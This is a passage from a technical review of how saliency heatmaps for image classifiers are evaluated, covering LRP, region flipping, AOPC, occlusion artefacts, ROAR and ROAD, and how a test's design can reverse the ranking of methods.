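Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij, the contribution of input i to that neuron, is the input's activation times the connection weight. The inner sum runs over all inputs i′ of neuron j, and the outer sum runs over all neurons j that input i feeds.

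Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contributed 4, 1 and −2, totaling 3. The inputs receive 8, 2 and −4, which add up to 6. Because every layer preserves the total, the pixel scores add up to the original output. A pixel with a negative score is evidence against the class.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.99, the total is only 0.01, so the inputs receive 400 and −399 times the neuron's relevance. Adding a small number ε to the size of the total before dividing limits these extreme values, but some of the relevance is lost. Another remedy is to treat positive and negative contributions separately. In the version Samek and colleagues used, the positive contributions together receive twice the neuron's relevance and the negative ones receive minus one times that relevance, which preserves the total exactly.

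A heatmap can preserve the total and still be wrong. Dividing the output equally among all the pixels would preserve it, and Bach and colleagues themselves gave an example of a rule that preserves the total but makes little sense. Checking whether the shares mean anything requires a separate test.

### What the curves showed

LRP heatmaps had the highest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution came second, well above random order, and sensitivity came last. The ranking was the same when Samek and colleagues left on dropout, a training procedure that randomly disables neurons.

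All the heatmaps beat random order by a much wider margin on ImageNet than on the two scene collections. Samek and colleagues explained that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so randomly chosen regions often matter. In a photograph of a single object, most random regions fall on unimportant background.

With the same network, sensitivity heatmaps did worse than random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the network's training on MIT Places. SUN397 photographs differ from those it was trained on, and its output may vary erratically around unfamiliar kinds of images. Sensitivity heatmaps use the gradient, which describes this local variation, so the problem would affect them more than the other two methods.

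This could explain why the heatmaps contained little information, but not why they did worse than random order, since a heatmap with no information should do about as well as random. To do worse, it has to favour regions whose destruction matters less than average. An example in the 2017 journal version by Samek and colleagues suggests how this could happen. In a photograph of a scooter, the sensitivity heatmap gave high values to the empty street because the score for "scooter" would have risen if something like a motorbike had appeared there, but destroying an empty street removes no evidence for the scooter. Samek and colleagues did not use this example to explain the SUN397 result, and it doesn't account for the better result on MIT Places, so the cause remains uncertain.

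The file sizes that they used as a secondary check averaged as follows for ImageNet.

| Format | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 177 KB | 164 KB | 154 KB |
| JPEG | 22 KB | 18 KB | 13 KB |

The three methods ranked in the same order by file size as by AOPC, but two unrelated measures would rank three methods the same way by chance one time in six.

### Can AOPC grade the network as well?

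Samek and colleagues also computed AOPC at different stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. They presented this only as first evidence, but suggested that a well-trained network relies on relevant structures in the image and so produces better heatmaps, which would make it possible to judge a network without labelled test images.

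A simpler explanation is that networks usually become more confident as they train. If the output for the predicted class is 0.3, flipping regions can lower it by at most 0.3, while an output of 0.9 can fall by up to 0.9. AOPC could therefore rise during training even if the heatmaps got no better at ranking regions. Comparing the heatmap's AOPC with that of a random order at the same training stage would remove part of this effect.

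A deeper problem is that the highest possible AOPC depends on how a network combines its inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The first uses the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1, and each input contributes exactly its weight. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives a score of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. (The paper divides by the number of steps instead of L + 1.) Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it depends mostly on one input.

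Edin and colleagues then searched all possible orders for short texts and several language models. The best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They proposed rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Rescaling often changed which models scored higher. It changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model much less, with a rank correlation between the original and rescaled scores of 0.81 to 0.99.

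Their experiments used text, but the arithmetic applies to images too. It supports how Samek and colleagues compared heatmap methods, since they tested all the methods on the same network and photographs. It undermines the CIFAR-10 result, which compares networks at different stages, and Samek and colleagues' remark that heatmaps were better on ImageNet than on the scene collections, because both the photographs and the network differed.

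*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the 2015 comparison, applied the procedure to text by deleting words in order of relevance. It took a similar view, warning that deleting words may affect different classifiers very differently, so the resulting curves do not show which classifier is easier to explain.

### What changed in the journal version

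The 2017 version kept the main results and dropped the table of file sizes, though it still plotted the sizes for individual images. It also explained why the regions were 9 by 9 pixels, which is roughly the size of the networks' filters and large enough for 100 regions to cover a substantial part of the image. An appendix repeated the comparison with regions 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels wide.

LRP came first at every region size, and deconvolution beat sensitivity only with regions of 9 and 19 pixels. Samek and colleagues pointed out that deconvolution heatmaps contain many shapes resembling the network's filters, which are up to 11 pixels wide. Flipping a region of about that size can wipe out a filter's whole response, while flipping a single pixel hardly affects it. They did not test this explanation separately.

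Region size also greatly affects how much of the image the test changes. One hundred single pixels make up about 0.2% of the image, while one hundred regions of 19 by 19 pixels make up about 70%. The appendix has no random baseline, because computing one would have taken too long, so it shows how the methods ranked but not whether each beat chance. Researchers later found that changing other parts of the test could change even which method ranked first.

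### Was the test fair to gradients?

The five researchers who ran the comparison were among the six who had introduced LRP, and they addressed the concern that this might bias the result. They argued that region flipping assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance, which does not depend on LRP's rule of preserving the total. They also used other people's networks unchanged and kept the LRP settings from their earlier work. If anything, they thought, the networks put LRP at a slight disadvantage. LRP treats an output of zero as complete uncertainty, but these networks had only learned to give the correct class the highest score, so an output of zero did not have that meaning.

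It is true that the test does not reward preserving the total. Doubling every score in a heatmap would break LRP's rule but leave the ranking and the AOPC unchanged. However, the test does favour methods that try to answer the same question as LRP. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explained the difference with an example about money. Suppose two investments determine your capital in ten years:

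capital = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂

You put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar is much better spent on the second. But the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000, so canceling the first would lose you far more.

Sensitivity heatmaps show how the output responds to a small change in each input, while region flipping measures something closer to the effect of removing the input. For a model that adds up its weighted inputs, the match between region flipping and LRP is exact. Setting input i to zero lowers the output by w_i × x_i, its weight times its value, which is also its LRP score. Replacing the input with noise that averages zero lowers the output by the same amount on average. Since AOPC counts the earliest losses most, ranking the inputs by their LRP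 scores gives the highest possible AOPC. Sensitivity ranks them by the size of w_i alone and ignores how large each input is. Deep networks are not simple sums, so LRP was not guaranteed to score higher, but it was at least designed to estimate the quantity being tested.

A different test would have favoured the gradient. For a small enough change to the whole image, moving opposite the gradient lowers the output fastest. Samek and colleagues acknowledged that sensitivity heatmaps address a "slightly different problem", and that the heatmaps' poor results don't contradict earlier work in which tiny changes to a whole image fooled a network. Destroying regions is the more relevant test for someone who wants to know what a decision was based on. The result is good evidence that the size of the gradient is a poor guide to what a network relied on, but it doesn't show that the gradient fails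 to describe how small changes affect the output.

Sensitivity heatmaps also use the size of the gradient and discard its sign, so they can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Destroying evidence against a class raises the output, which lowers AOPC. A simple fix is gradient × input, which keeps the sign and multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. In the investment example, it gives exactly $105,000 and $10,000.

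Gradient × input is closely related to LRP. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved that the two give the same result when a network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as rectification is, and ε shrinks to zero. Ancona and colleagues also proved this for networks with rectification. The networks in the 2015 comparison included a normalization step that isn't piecewise linear, so the match there would be only approximate. Even so, including gradient × input would have shown how much of LRP's lead came from keeping the sign and multiplying by the pixel values.

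The stabilizer, ε, seems to have improved LRP's results a good deal, although Bach and colleagues had introduced it to avoid division by numbers near zero. Samek and colleagues reported that ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01, which is close to gradient × input, and in the 2017 appendix ε = 1 did better still. They tested several versions of LRP, including one they added after seeing the first results, which gave LRP more chances to win than its competitors had. More recent work has sometimes dropped the stabilizer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing this form of LRP as gradient × input, partly because the choice of ε is fairly arbitrary.

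LRP also beat sensitivity in other settings. Arras and colleagues found that it identified relevant words better in a test that deleted them from newsgroup posts. The two methods agreed on the single most relevant word in 81.9% of the documents they compared, but on the top four in only 4.0%, so they differed mostly further down the ranking. *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients Based on Susceptibility-Weighted Images* used AOPC on brain scans from 66 people. LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method, scored highest, while sensitivity did much worse but still beat random order. The researchers had first chosen the versions of LRP and DeepLIFT by eye, picking those whose heatmaps looked less noisy. These studies make it less likely that LRP's win was peculiar to two networks, but they also remove or replace whole parts of the input, which favours LRP.

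### What the score ignores

AOPC depends only on how a heatmap ranks the regions, so a heatmap that gives three regions the scores 100, 2 and 1 gets the same AOPC as one that gives them 3, 2 and 1. A viewer would conclude from the first heatmap that a single region decided the network's output, and from the second that all three contributed. At most one of these conclusions can be right, but region flipping can't show which. The order of the regions after the first L doesn't affect AOPC either. Samek and colleagues accepted this because they cared mainly about the most relevant parts.

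Ancona and colleagues proposed a test called Sensitivity-n that does use the sizes of the scores. It removes a random set of n pixels and compares the change in the output with the sum of those pixels' scores. They repeated this for 100 random sets per image, on about a thousand images from each data set, and calculated the correlation between the changes and the sums. Occluding one pixel at a time gave the highest correlation when n was small, but the correlation fell steadily as n grew. They proved that none of the methods they studied can match the output changes exactly for every n unless the network behaves like a simple weighted sum. A single score per pixel can't represent cases where two pixels matter only together, or where either one is enough.

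Region flipping has the same limitation. The car's score is 0.9 with one or both wheels visible and 0.1 with neither. A heatmap that correctly ranks the two wheels first produces drops of 0, 0 and 0.8 after zero, one and two flips, for an AOPC of 0.27. If the score instead fell to 0.1 as soon as one wheel was hidden, the same ranking would produce drops of 0, 0.8 and 0.8, for an AOPC of 0.53. The ranking is as good as possible in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the network.

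Because pixels interact, which heatmap scores better can even depend on when the test stops. Ancona and colleagues compared single-pixel occlusion with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the image gradually changes from blank to its final form. On an image of a handwritten zero, they set pixels to zero one at a time in the order each heatmap ranked them. The output changed faster with the occlusion ranking at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion was better at finding pixels that matter individually, and Integrated Gradients at finding pixels that matter as a group.

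The score also depends on which output researchers track. Samek and colleagues tracked the network's output for one class, but some researchers track accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that accuracy can mislead even for a simple weighted sum. If a patch of fur raises the scores for "pomeranian" and "wolf" equally, destroying it lowers both and leaves the label unchanged. A heatmap for "pomeranian" that ranks the fur first would be correct, but that step would not improve the heatmap's score. Researchers still use accuracy, though. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tracks it while removing the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked regions, and also uses other measures based on gradual removal.

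AOPC also doesn't measure whether a person can learn anything from the heatmap. Samek and colleagues left this out on purpose because they wanted to know what was relevant to the classifier, not what looked relevant to people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared three automatic scores with a measure of how useful heatmaps were to people in practice. One was Deletion, which is closely related to region flipping and also removes the most important parts first. All three scores predicted usefulness poorly, and on ImageNet none of the heatmap methods helped people.

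## Does replacing a patch only remove information?

Occlusion and region flipping both treat a fall in the network's output as a sign that evidence has gone. But a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so nobody can simply take a patch out. The experimenter has to put something in its place, such as grey, black, noise, blur or generated content, and the network responds to this replacement value as well as to the loss. The measured drop therefore has two parts:

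f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x without p)] + [f(x without p) − f(x′)]

x′ is the altered image, and f(x without p) is the output the network would give if patch p were missing. The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence in the patch, and the second is the effect of the replacement. Suppose the output falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but would have fallen only to 0.8 with the patch missing. The lost evidence then accounts for 0.1 of the drop and the replacement for 0.4. The experimenter sees only the total of 0.5, because a convolutional network cannot compute f(x without p).

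Bach and colleagues pointed out that a grey box cannot hide a grey road. The noise that Samek and colleagues used avoids this problem, but photographs rarely contain squares of noise. An image with a hundred such squares is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, and nothing in training ensures a sensible output for it. Averaging over repeated draws of the noise cancels the quirks of any particular draw, but every draw still produces an off-distribution image.

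### What a replacement can add

The colour of a replacement patch can hide too little or suggest something new. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring covered segments of an image: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid the least from the network, especially when the image was cut into many small segments, because a small segment is often nearly uniform already, like the grey road. A black or pink segment hides more, but it may also resemble part of another object.

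Replacing a patch also adds edges and texture. A grey square over part of a lawn has four straight sides that were not in the original photograph, and scattered black pixels look like speckle. Early layers of these networks respond strongly to edges and fine patterns, so the added marks can disturb all the later layers too.

Finally, the outline of the removed area can carry information. If a heatmap marks a whole dog and the experimenter blacks out those pixels, the dog's silhouette remains. A network trained only on ordinary photographs may not recognize the silhouette, but one trained on such images could learn to.

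### How much damage do black squares do?

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as their main convolutional network. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked them out one after another. When they covered parts of a photograph of a flatworm, the predicted label changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they covered.

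With half the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50 also assigned a large share of the photographs across the collection to a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Losing evidence would explain why the network made mistakes, but not why it labelled so many unrelated photographs as mazes. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

They also checked whether the network was still using the visible parts of the image. When a label changed, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close the new label was to the old one. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the new labels were largely unrelated to the photograph. Labels changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least salient patches first.

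Replacing patches with the average colour of the data set, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results. Blur caused less bias, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed. The bias appeared with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide and was weaker with very large ones.

These tests covered many patches at once, so they are more relevant to region flipping than to a single sliding square. A square of fixed size also adds a similar disturbance at every position. If the disturbance were identical everywhere, it would shift the whole occlusion map by a constant and leave the pattern intact. In practice it varies, because a grey square stands out more against snow than against a road.

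Looking at the new label is an easy check. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the Pomeranian's face, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball", and the photograph did contain a tennis ball. That is much better evidence that the face mattered than a change to "crossword puzzle" would have been.

### Does a random order cancel the damage?

The usual safeguard is to compare replacing regions in the heatmap's order with replacing them in random order. If both orders add the same amount of noise to the image, the damage from the noise should cancel, leaving only the difference in the evidence removed. This requires the damage from the noise to depend on how much of the image the experimenter replaces, not on which parts.

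Replacing patches can also add artificial edges, and simple geometry suggests that the amount depends on how the patches are arranged. In their comparison, Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels for each heatmap. The outline of these regions is 360 pixels long if they form a solid ten-by-ten block, but totals 3,600 pixels if none of them touch. A random order scatters the regions, while many heatmaps cluster them on an object, so the random order can add several times as much artificial edge.

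*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows the effect with single pixels. It compares several kinds of heatmap on VGG-16, replacing pixels with black or with noise. At first, removing pixels at random lowered the score faster than removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth blobs. The three methods that pick out isolated pixels (plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation) outscored the three that pick out adjoining ones.

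A follow-up experiment came closer to separating the two influences. It removed the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, between 15,000 and 30,000 of the image's 50,176, in random order. The output fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. If only evidence mattered and Grad-CAM ranked it correctly, shuffling should have slowed the fall. Evidently, scattering the removed pixels lowered the output in itself, and choosing them from the area Grad-CAM had marked lowered it further.

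A larger comparison shows the same pattern in its averages. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, scored 14 heatmap methods on 15 combinations of network and data set. One of their tests, Deletion, set removed pixels to zero, and a lower score was better. Random noise used as a heatmap scored 0.302. Eight of the nine methods related to Grad-CAM did worse, while all five that work from gradients at individual pixels did better. The gaps were mostly small compared with the variation between combinations, so the ranking of individual methods means little. But the split between the two families is what we would expect if scattering the removed pixels caused damage of its own.

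Random order can therefore be harder to beat than it looks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if removal only took information away, a random order should on average be the worst strategy, but random gaps can also add patterns that confuse the network. A heatmap that does worse than a random order may still be informative. A fairer baseline would be as clumpy as the heatmap, such as a heatmap made for a different photograph.

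In some cases the damage is so large that different rankings have similar effects. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, which covers random combinations of patches, fits a weighted sum that predicts the class score from which patches are visible, and uses the weights as the heatmap. They removed the top-ranked patches from ResNet-50's input images using four rankings: LIME's ranking for ResNet-50, one for the same architecture trained from a different random start, one for a different type of network, and a random one. All four changed ResNet-50's predicted labels at about the same rate.

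This problem does not obviously overturn LRP's win in the 2015 comparison. The sensitivity heatmaps were the noisiest, judging by file size, so scattered regions should have unfairly helped them, but they still came last. The comparison with random order is harder to interpret because the random regions were probably more scattered than those of any heatmap.

### Retraining on the damaged images

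If damaged images are a problem because the network has never seen any, one answer is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called their version remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
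3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmap.

They first removed pixels at random, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet.

| Images | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random | Original | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random | Retrained | 63.53% |

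Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, so the original network had almost completely failed. But the remaining tenth of the pixels contained enough information for a new network to classify nearly two-thirds of the photographs correctly. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore happened because it couldn't handle the altered images, not because they lacked the necessary information.

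The heatmaps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining they did no better than random removal on any of three data sets, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, did no better. Two of its variants did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

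The drawback of retraining is that the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly when the last copy of that information was removed.

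Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show how far the two networks can diverge. Each example had 16 inputs, and only four contained the signal that determined the label. All 16 contained the same random disturbance, at different strengths. The researchers ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until those 12 were gone. They took this as proof that the test without retraining had given a bad ranking a good score.

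Another reading is that the original model did rely on the 12 uninformative inputs, and its accuracy fell for that reason. The model was a weighted sum fitted by least squares, and the best such sum uses those inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. A sound engineer does something similar with a second microphone that picks up only the hum of the room, and unplugging that microphone spoils the recording even though it carries no speech. The retrained model could do without the 12 inputs because it learned to cancel the disturbance using the other four. Retraining therefore correctly showed where the signal was in the data but gave the wrong answer about what the original model used.

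*GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction, describing ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a data set. Someone who wants to know why a particular network misread a photograph needs to know which features that network used.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The benchmark required 1,350 trained networks to cover 18 kinds of heatmap, five levels of removal and three data sets, with five repetitions of each combination. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10.

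### When the gap gives the answer away

A retrained network can also learn from where the removed patches are. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. An accurate heatmap marks the object, so the experimenter blacks out the left side in half of the images and the right side in the other half. The object is gone, but a new network can classify every image correctly by finding the black area. Accuracy does not fall, so the accurate heatmap gets a bad score.

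Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, used this example and then tested whether the problem occurs with real images. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels a heatmap would remove. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images and 10% for guessing.

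They described the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

- C is the class, M is the mask, and x′ is the altered image.
- I(x′; C) is what the altered image reveals about the class. It limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach.
- I(x′; C | M) is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. This is the quantity the test should measure.
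- I(M; C) is what the mask alone reveals about the class.
- I(M; C | x′) is what the mask adds for someone who already has the altered image.

If every removed pixel has the same colour, a network can recover the mask from the altered image. The last term is then zero, so nothing offsets I(M; C) and the leak counts in full. Rong and colleagues confirmed that this was nearly true by training a small network to spot the replaced pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement colour was fixed.

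To make the gaps harder to detect, they set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their averages depend on one another, so a program solves for all of them together. They then added a little random noise to hide the regularity. The small network was much worse at detecting pixels filled in this way.

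This filling also made retraining less necessary. The correlation between the rankings of eight heatmap methods with and without retraining rose from 0.15 with a fixed colour to 0.84 with the neighbour average. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test remove and debias, or ROAD. Testing one heatmap method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

The high correlation shows that the two tests agree, but both could still be wrong. The filling may also work less well on large gaps. Averages of neighbouring pixels spread inwards from the edges, so a wide gap becomes a featureless blur that a network could probably detect.

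### Filling the gap with something plausible

A more ambitious approach is to fill the gap with plausible pixels. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues proposed sampling likely values for the missing patch, given the rest of the image, and averaging the network's outputs over the samples. This average serves as the altered output f(x′). It depends less on any one filling, and a good filling has no grey square or hard edge that could affect the output.

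Each sample requires another run of the network. With ten samples per position, an occlusion map with 4,356 positions of the square would need 43,560 runs. Generative models can produce more convincing content, but they need training first, which is partly why Rong and colleagues preferred their neighbour average.

A good filling also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose the square covers one eye of a dog, and a capable generative model reconstructs the eye from the rest of the face. The network's output hardly changes, so the occlusion map shows almost no effect there, even if the network relies heavily on eyes. This is correct in one sense, since the eye added little information that the rest of the face did not imply. But the better the filling, the more the map reflects how surprising a patch is given its surroundings, instead of what the network used. The map also depends on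 what the generative model has learned, so an odd result could come from either that model or the network being studied.

Plausible filling doesn't remove every artefact either. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran pixel flipping with simple inpainting, which fills gaps from the surrounding image, to avoid visible marks. With Integrated Gradients, the network's score fell by far the most steeply at first, then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a network, and says occlusion and LRP were not affected by them. Apparently, a method can still give high ranks to pixels whose replacement disrupts the network's output without removing much evidence.

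### Do blurry heatmaps have an advantage?

Scattered gaps do extra damage to a network that has never seen them. After retraining, the advantage goes the other way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, whose revised version appeared at a workshop in 2026, compared two ways of removing pixels that use no heatmap at all. One removes single pixels at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and measured accuracy:

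| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither mask contains any information about a network, but ROAR would score the rectangle as a far better explanation. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can infer a missing pixel from those around it, but it can't infer the middle of a large hole.

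This casts doubt on the results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners of the original benchmark. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Both methods clearly beat the random baseline, but that baseline removed scattered pixels. A random rectangle would have been much harder to beat, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of their lead came from locating the important pixels.

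Song and colleagues also blurred existing heatmaps before using them. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across different kinds of heatmap, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining. In 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported that smoothing its own heatmaps raised their ROAR results to the level of the best methods.

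Some of the improvement from blurring may be deserved, because a noisy heatmap may contain good information about where the important area is, and blurring could bring it out. That explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangle. ROAD also favoured blurred heatmaps at least as often as ROAR did, which undermines the idea that careful filling solves the problem. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each heatmap's smoothness next to its score.

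### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik and colleagues change every colour value in the image by one step on the 0 to 255 scale instead of removing anything. Each value goes up or down, whichever the gradient indicates will hurt the network's answer most. The change is too small to see, but the probability of the correct class usually collapses. They then undo the changes in the order given by the heatmap. The faster the probability recovers, the better the heatmap scores.

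The resulting curves are much steadier. The probability moved in the expected direction, or stayed level, at 97% of the steps, compared with 65% for Deletion. The test also ranked two deliberately bad heatmaps correctly, placing random noise last and a simple edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of network and data set. Under Deletion, noise came last in only two combinations and the edge detector second to last in three.

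However, the gradient determines the changes, which gives gradient-based heatmaps an advantage. In a network that computes a weighted sum of its pixels, undoing the change to pixel i restores the output by an amount proportional to the size of its weight w_i, whatever the pixel's value. The best possible ranking is therefore by the size of the weights, which is what a sensitivity heatmap shows. Deep networks are more complicated, but the results fit this explanation. SmoothGrad came first and plain gradients second on each of the three data sets, averaged over networks. Nieradzik and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad was the best method available. A more cautious conclusion is that it is the best at finding pixels where a tiny, carefully aimed change has the most effect. The researchers got the same ranking with a stronger attack, but that attack also follows the gradient.

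### Leaving the patch out

Some networks don't need a replacement for a removed patch. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can delete some and run the network on the rest. The network can then compute f(x without p), the middle term in the equation at the start of this section.

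Jain and colleagues tested token deletion on ViT-S, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50. For many photographs, the network's label stayed the same even after large parts of the image were removed, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. With half the patches missing, its labels were still spread across the categories. Some of this advantage comes from the network itself, because blacking out patches also affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50. Deleting the tokens affected ViT-S even less.

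Unlike ResNet-50, ViT-S responded differently to good and bad rankings. This is more telling than its stability, since a network that ignored every deletion would be perfectly stable but a poor test subject. Of the four LIME rankings, the one from ViT-S's own heatmap changed its labels fastest when the top-ranked patches were removed, followed by the one from a second ViT-S trained from a different random start. The ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

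Convolutional networks can't delete patches from their input, but they can learn to tolerate gaps. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out in each training image, and its own LIME ranking then clearly beat the other three. Because the gaps in training were random, their shape carried no information about the class, and a single retrained network could be used to test every kind of heatmap. Retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Retraining ViT-S in the same way barely changed its results, which suggests that the transformer had not needed it.

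Even so, the retrained ResNet-50 is a different network from the one being explained. It was also trained on images with randomly scattered gaps, so removing one large block based on a heatmap still produces an image unlike those it was trained on.

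## Do rankings of heatmaps hold when the test is changed?

In the 2015 comparison, LRP came first and sensitivity heatmaps last. Samek and colleagues replaced image regions with noise, starting with the region ranked most relevant. Other researchers have since varied the replacement, the order and the network, and have often obtained different rankings.

### Starting from the other end

Researchers can also test a heatmap by destroying the lowest-ranked regions first. If the ranking is good, the output should stay high for as long as possible, so a low AOPC is better in this test. They call this order "least relevant first" and the reverse order "most relevant first".

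The two orders can rank heatmaps differently. Suppose a network's "boat" score for a photograph depends on which of three regions are visible, as follows.

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Hull, sail and water | 0.9 |
| Hull and sail | 0.9 |
| Hull and water | 0.8 |
| Sail and water | 0.5 |
| Sail only | 0.4 |
| Hull only | 0.2 |
| Water only | 0.1 |
| None | 0 |

A hull by itself could be a bathtub, but a hull on water is clearly a boat. Two heatmaps disagree about whether the hull or the sail matters more:

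| Heatmap's ranking | Scores, most relevant first | Scores, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, sail, water | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| Sail, hull, water | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0 |

Removing the most relevant regions first favours the heatmap that ranks the hull highest, because the score falls faster. Removing the least relevant regions first favours the heatmap that ranks the sail highest, because the score stays higher. The results differ because removing the hull lowers the score more when every other region is present, but the sail alone gives a higher score than the hull alone. If the score were a sum of separate contributions from each region, both orders would favour the same ranking.

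Most experiments also stop long before the whole image is destroyed. Samek and colleagues, for example, destroyed 15.7% of each photograph. With that limit, destroying the most relevant regions first tests only the top of a heatmap's ranking, and destroying the least relevant first tests only the bottom, so a heatmap could easily do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Do different images give the same verdict?

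Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested both orders on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy. They compared four kinds of heatmap:

- sensitivity
- gradient × input
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that passes back only positive contributions
- SHAP, which approximates Shapley values

The comparison included an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a baseline. In each of the 10,000 test images, up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels were replaced with either the average colour of the data set or random colours.

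When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking was the same for both replacements, but it was roughly the reverse of the ranking with the most relevant first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last.

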